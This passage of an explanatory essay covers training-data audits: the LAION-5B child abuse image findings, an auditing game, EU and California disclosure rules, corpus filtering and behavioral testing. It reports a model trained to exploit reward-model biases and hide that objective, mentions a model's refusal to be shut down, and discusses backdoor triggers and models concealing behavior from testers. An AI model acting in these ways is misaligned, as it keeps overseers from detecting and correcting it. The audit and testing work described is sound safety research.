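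The similarity search, a form of selective sampling, more than quadrupled the number of hits in one segment of the dataset. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 initial matches in that segment led to 2,773 similar candidates, and the 1,954 that were still online produced 88 more hits. Nearly 30 percent of the candidates had disappeared from the web. An auditor needs the data as the developer downloaded it, and a list of links doesn't guarantee that.

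The study of the LAION-5B dataset found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse images, and outside organizations validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. These figures count only what the researchers found, so they set a lower limit. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) noted that the researchers had checked only some of the files and that thousands more images had probably gone undetected.

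LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. It released a cleaned version eight months later, after working with Stanford and with anti-abuse organizations in Canada and the United Kingdom, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. LAION removed 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. 404 Media quoted LAION as cautioning that many of these links were probably dead, so 2,236 is an upper limit on how many led to child abuse images. That limit covers only the listed links, and the dataset could still contain unlisted material.

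LAION claimed only that the new version of the dataset was free of the links to suspected material that its partners had gathered up to July 2024. This claim is about a complete search for known items and doesn't depend on any statistical model.

A random sample would have been a poor way to find these images. If the dataset contained exactly 2,236 of them, a random sample of 5 million entries would include about two on average, and none 15 percent of the time. But the targeted search can't provide an upper limit on the total, because nobody knows how likely it was to find images unlike the known ones. A random sample alongside it would have given a loose limit. If 5 million random entries had included none of these images, the dataset could still contain up to about 3,500.

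The Stanford audit also counted images without estimating their influence on any model. A count is enough to justify removing illegal material. But cleaning the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it, and Thiel made separate recommendations for altering those models.

### What access to training data contributed in an auditing game

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could discover a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores a model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, which didn't know the objective, investigated the model using behavioral tests, tools for examining its internal workings, and analysis of its training data.

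Several teams identified the objective and the specific biases, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed. This is good evidence that training data can reveal something that a model conceals in its answers. It is weaker evidence of how much the data helped, because only one team lacked access and the teams may have differed in other ways, such as skill.

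The task was also different from estimating an undiscovered top share. The auditors had to work out what the model was trying to do, and a few informative documents can be enough for that. A small random sample will usually contain such documents if they are common, but not if there are only a few hundred in a billion.

### Why the largest websites need not be the most influential

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. The summary covers every stage of training, but in much less detail than an auditor would need. For text, a developer selects one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer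 doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works.

For web pages that a developer collects, the summary must list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and a list ranked by size suits a large publisher that wants to know whether a developer used its site.

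A site's size is a poor measure of its influence on a behavior because documents on different sites can have very different effects. Suppose a news site has a million pages that each contribute 0.001 units of influence on a harmful reply, while a small forum has 20 pages that each contribute 100 units. The forum contributes 2,000 units and the news site only 1,000, but a list of the largest sites would include only the news site.

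A list of the largest 10 percent of sites would miss influential documents even if a document's source had no effect on its influence. Suppose the number of documents per site follows a power law with a tail index of 1.1. The listed sites would then hold about 81 percent of the documents. If every document had the same chance of being highly influential, about 38 of the 200 most influential ones would come from unlisted sites. The list also wouldn't show which of the many listed sites held the rest.

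Much of the web text in a corpus may not appear in the domain list, because developers report public datasets separately, including snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data they used for that type of content, such as text or images, and can describe smaller ones in general terms. For content licensed from rights holders, they need to disclose only that they have such agreements and what types of content these cover.

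### Disclosure rules in force in late 2026

Companies have had to publish a summary for new models in the European Union since August 2, 2025, and have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Few companies complied at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses the five documents found in a January 2026 search. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One was a document that resembled the template but that Microsoft didn't present as the required summary.

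Blankvoort and colleagues graded the summaries on up to 242 points, such as whether each field was complete and clear. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency, while Microsoft's received 33 percent. These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Even a perfect summary wouldn't let an outsider draw a random sample of training documents or calculate their influence.

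The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The maximum fine for failing to publish a summary is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The AI Office can check whether a company has completed the template correctly, but it doesn't check whether particular works were in the training data.

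The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the authorities had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules and had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form. Until then, many developers had provided only brief information or none.

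*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to develop the ability to check claims about things like computing power and test results. An audit of training data would need the same kind of independent check.

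Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers to disclose a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired them and how it cleaned them. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists general sources such as public websites, licensed datasets and user data. A federal court denied xAI's challenge to the law in March, and the company is appealing.

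Orr argues that even a more detailed list of contents wouldn't make developers accountable, because it wouldn't explain why they chose the data. A record of those choices would also help a data auditor, who needs to know before drawing a sample whether the developer removed some documents or repeated others many times.

### Filtering the corpus before training

A developer could spend the audit's budget on filtering instead. If running a classifier on a document costs 1/200 as much as computing its influence score, the developer in the running example could check all billion documents for the same $50,000 as the sample. Filtering also prevents harm instead of explaining it afterward, and it can remove every copy of a dangerous passage, even if each copy's influence score would be low.

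A filter removes only what it detects. LAION had developed filters it called rigorous, but Thiel still found abuse material in its dataset. Some influential text also looks harmless, such as the science fiction story that ranked first for influence on the shutdown refusal. A filter strict enough to remove all such text would also remove a lot of ordinary writing.

Sampling is a good way to check a filter. Suppose a corpus contains 8,000 recognizably harmful documents and a filter removes 90 percent of them. A random sample of one in 200 of the remaining documents would contain about four of the 800 harmful ones left, and would contain none of them only 2 percent of the time. If reviewers can recognize the documents by reading them, this check doesn't require influence scores. The developer can do it before training, while they can still improve the filter.

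### Testing the model's behavior directly

Behavioral testing measures the risk directly. Testers don't need the training data, and their results include the effects of redundant documents, interactions between documents and any later training. These results are usually more relevant to deciding whether to release a model than an estimate of where the behavior came from.

Tests also rely on samples. If a model gives no harmful reply to a million randomly chosen prompts, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of harmful replies at about three per million for prompts of that kind. A model that receives a billion such prompts could still give about 3,000 harmful replies. The limit doesn't apply to prompts unlike those in the test, so it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger the testers never try. A model may also conceal what testers are looking for, as the model in the auditing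 game had learned to do in training.

A data audit is most useful once tests have found a harmful behavior and the developer has to choose between removing a few documents and a broader remedy, such as a stricter filter or further training. Auditors can also find things to test by reading the training data. For example, an unusual phrase that appears in hundreds of otherwise unrelated documents could be a trigger, and testers can check this in minutes by adding the phrase to their prompts.
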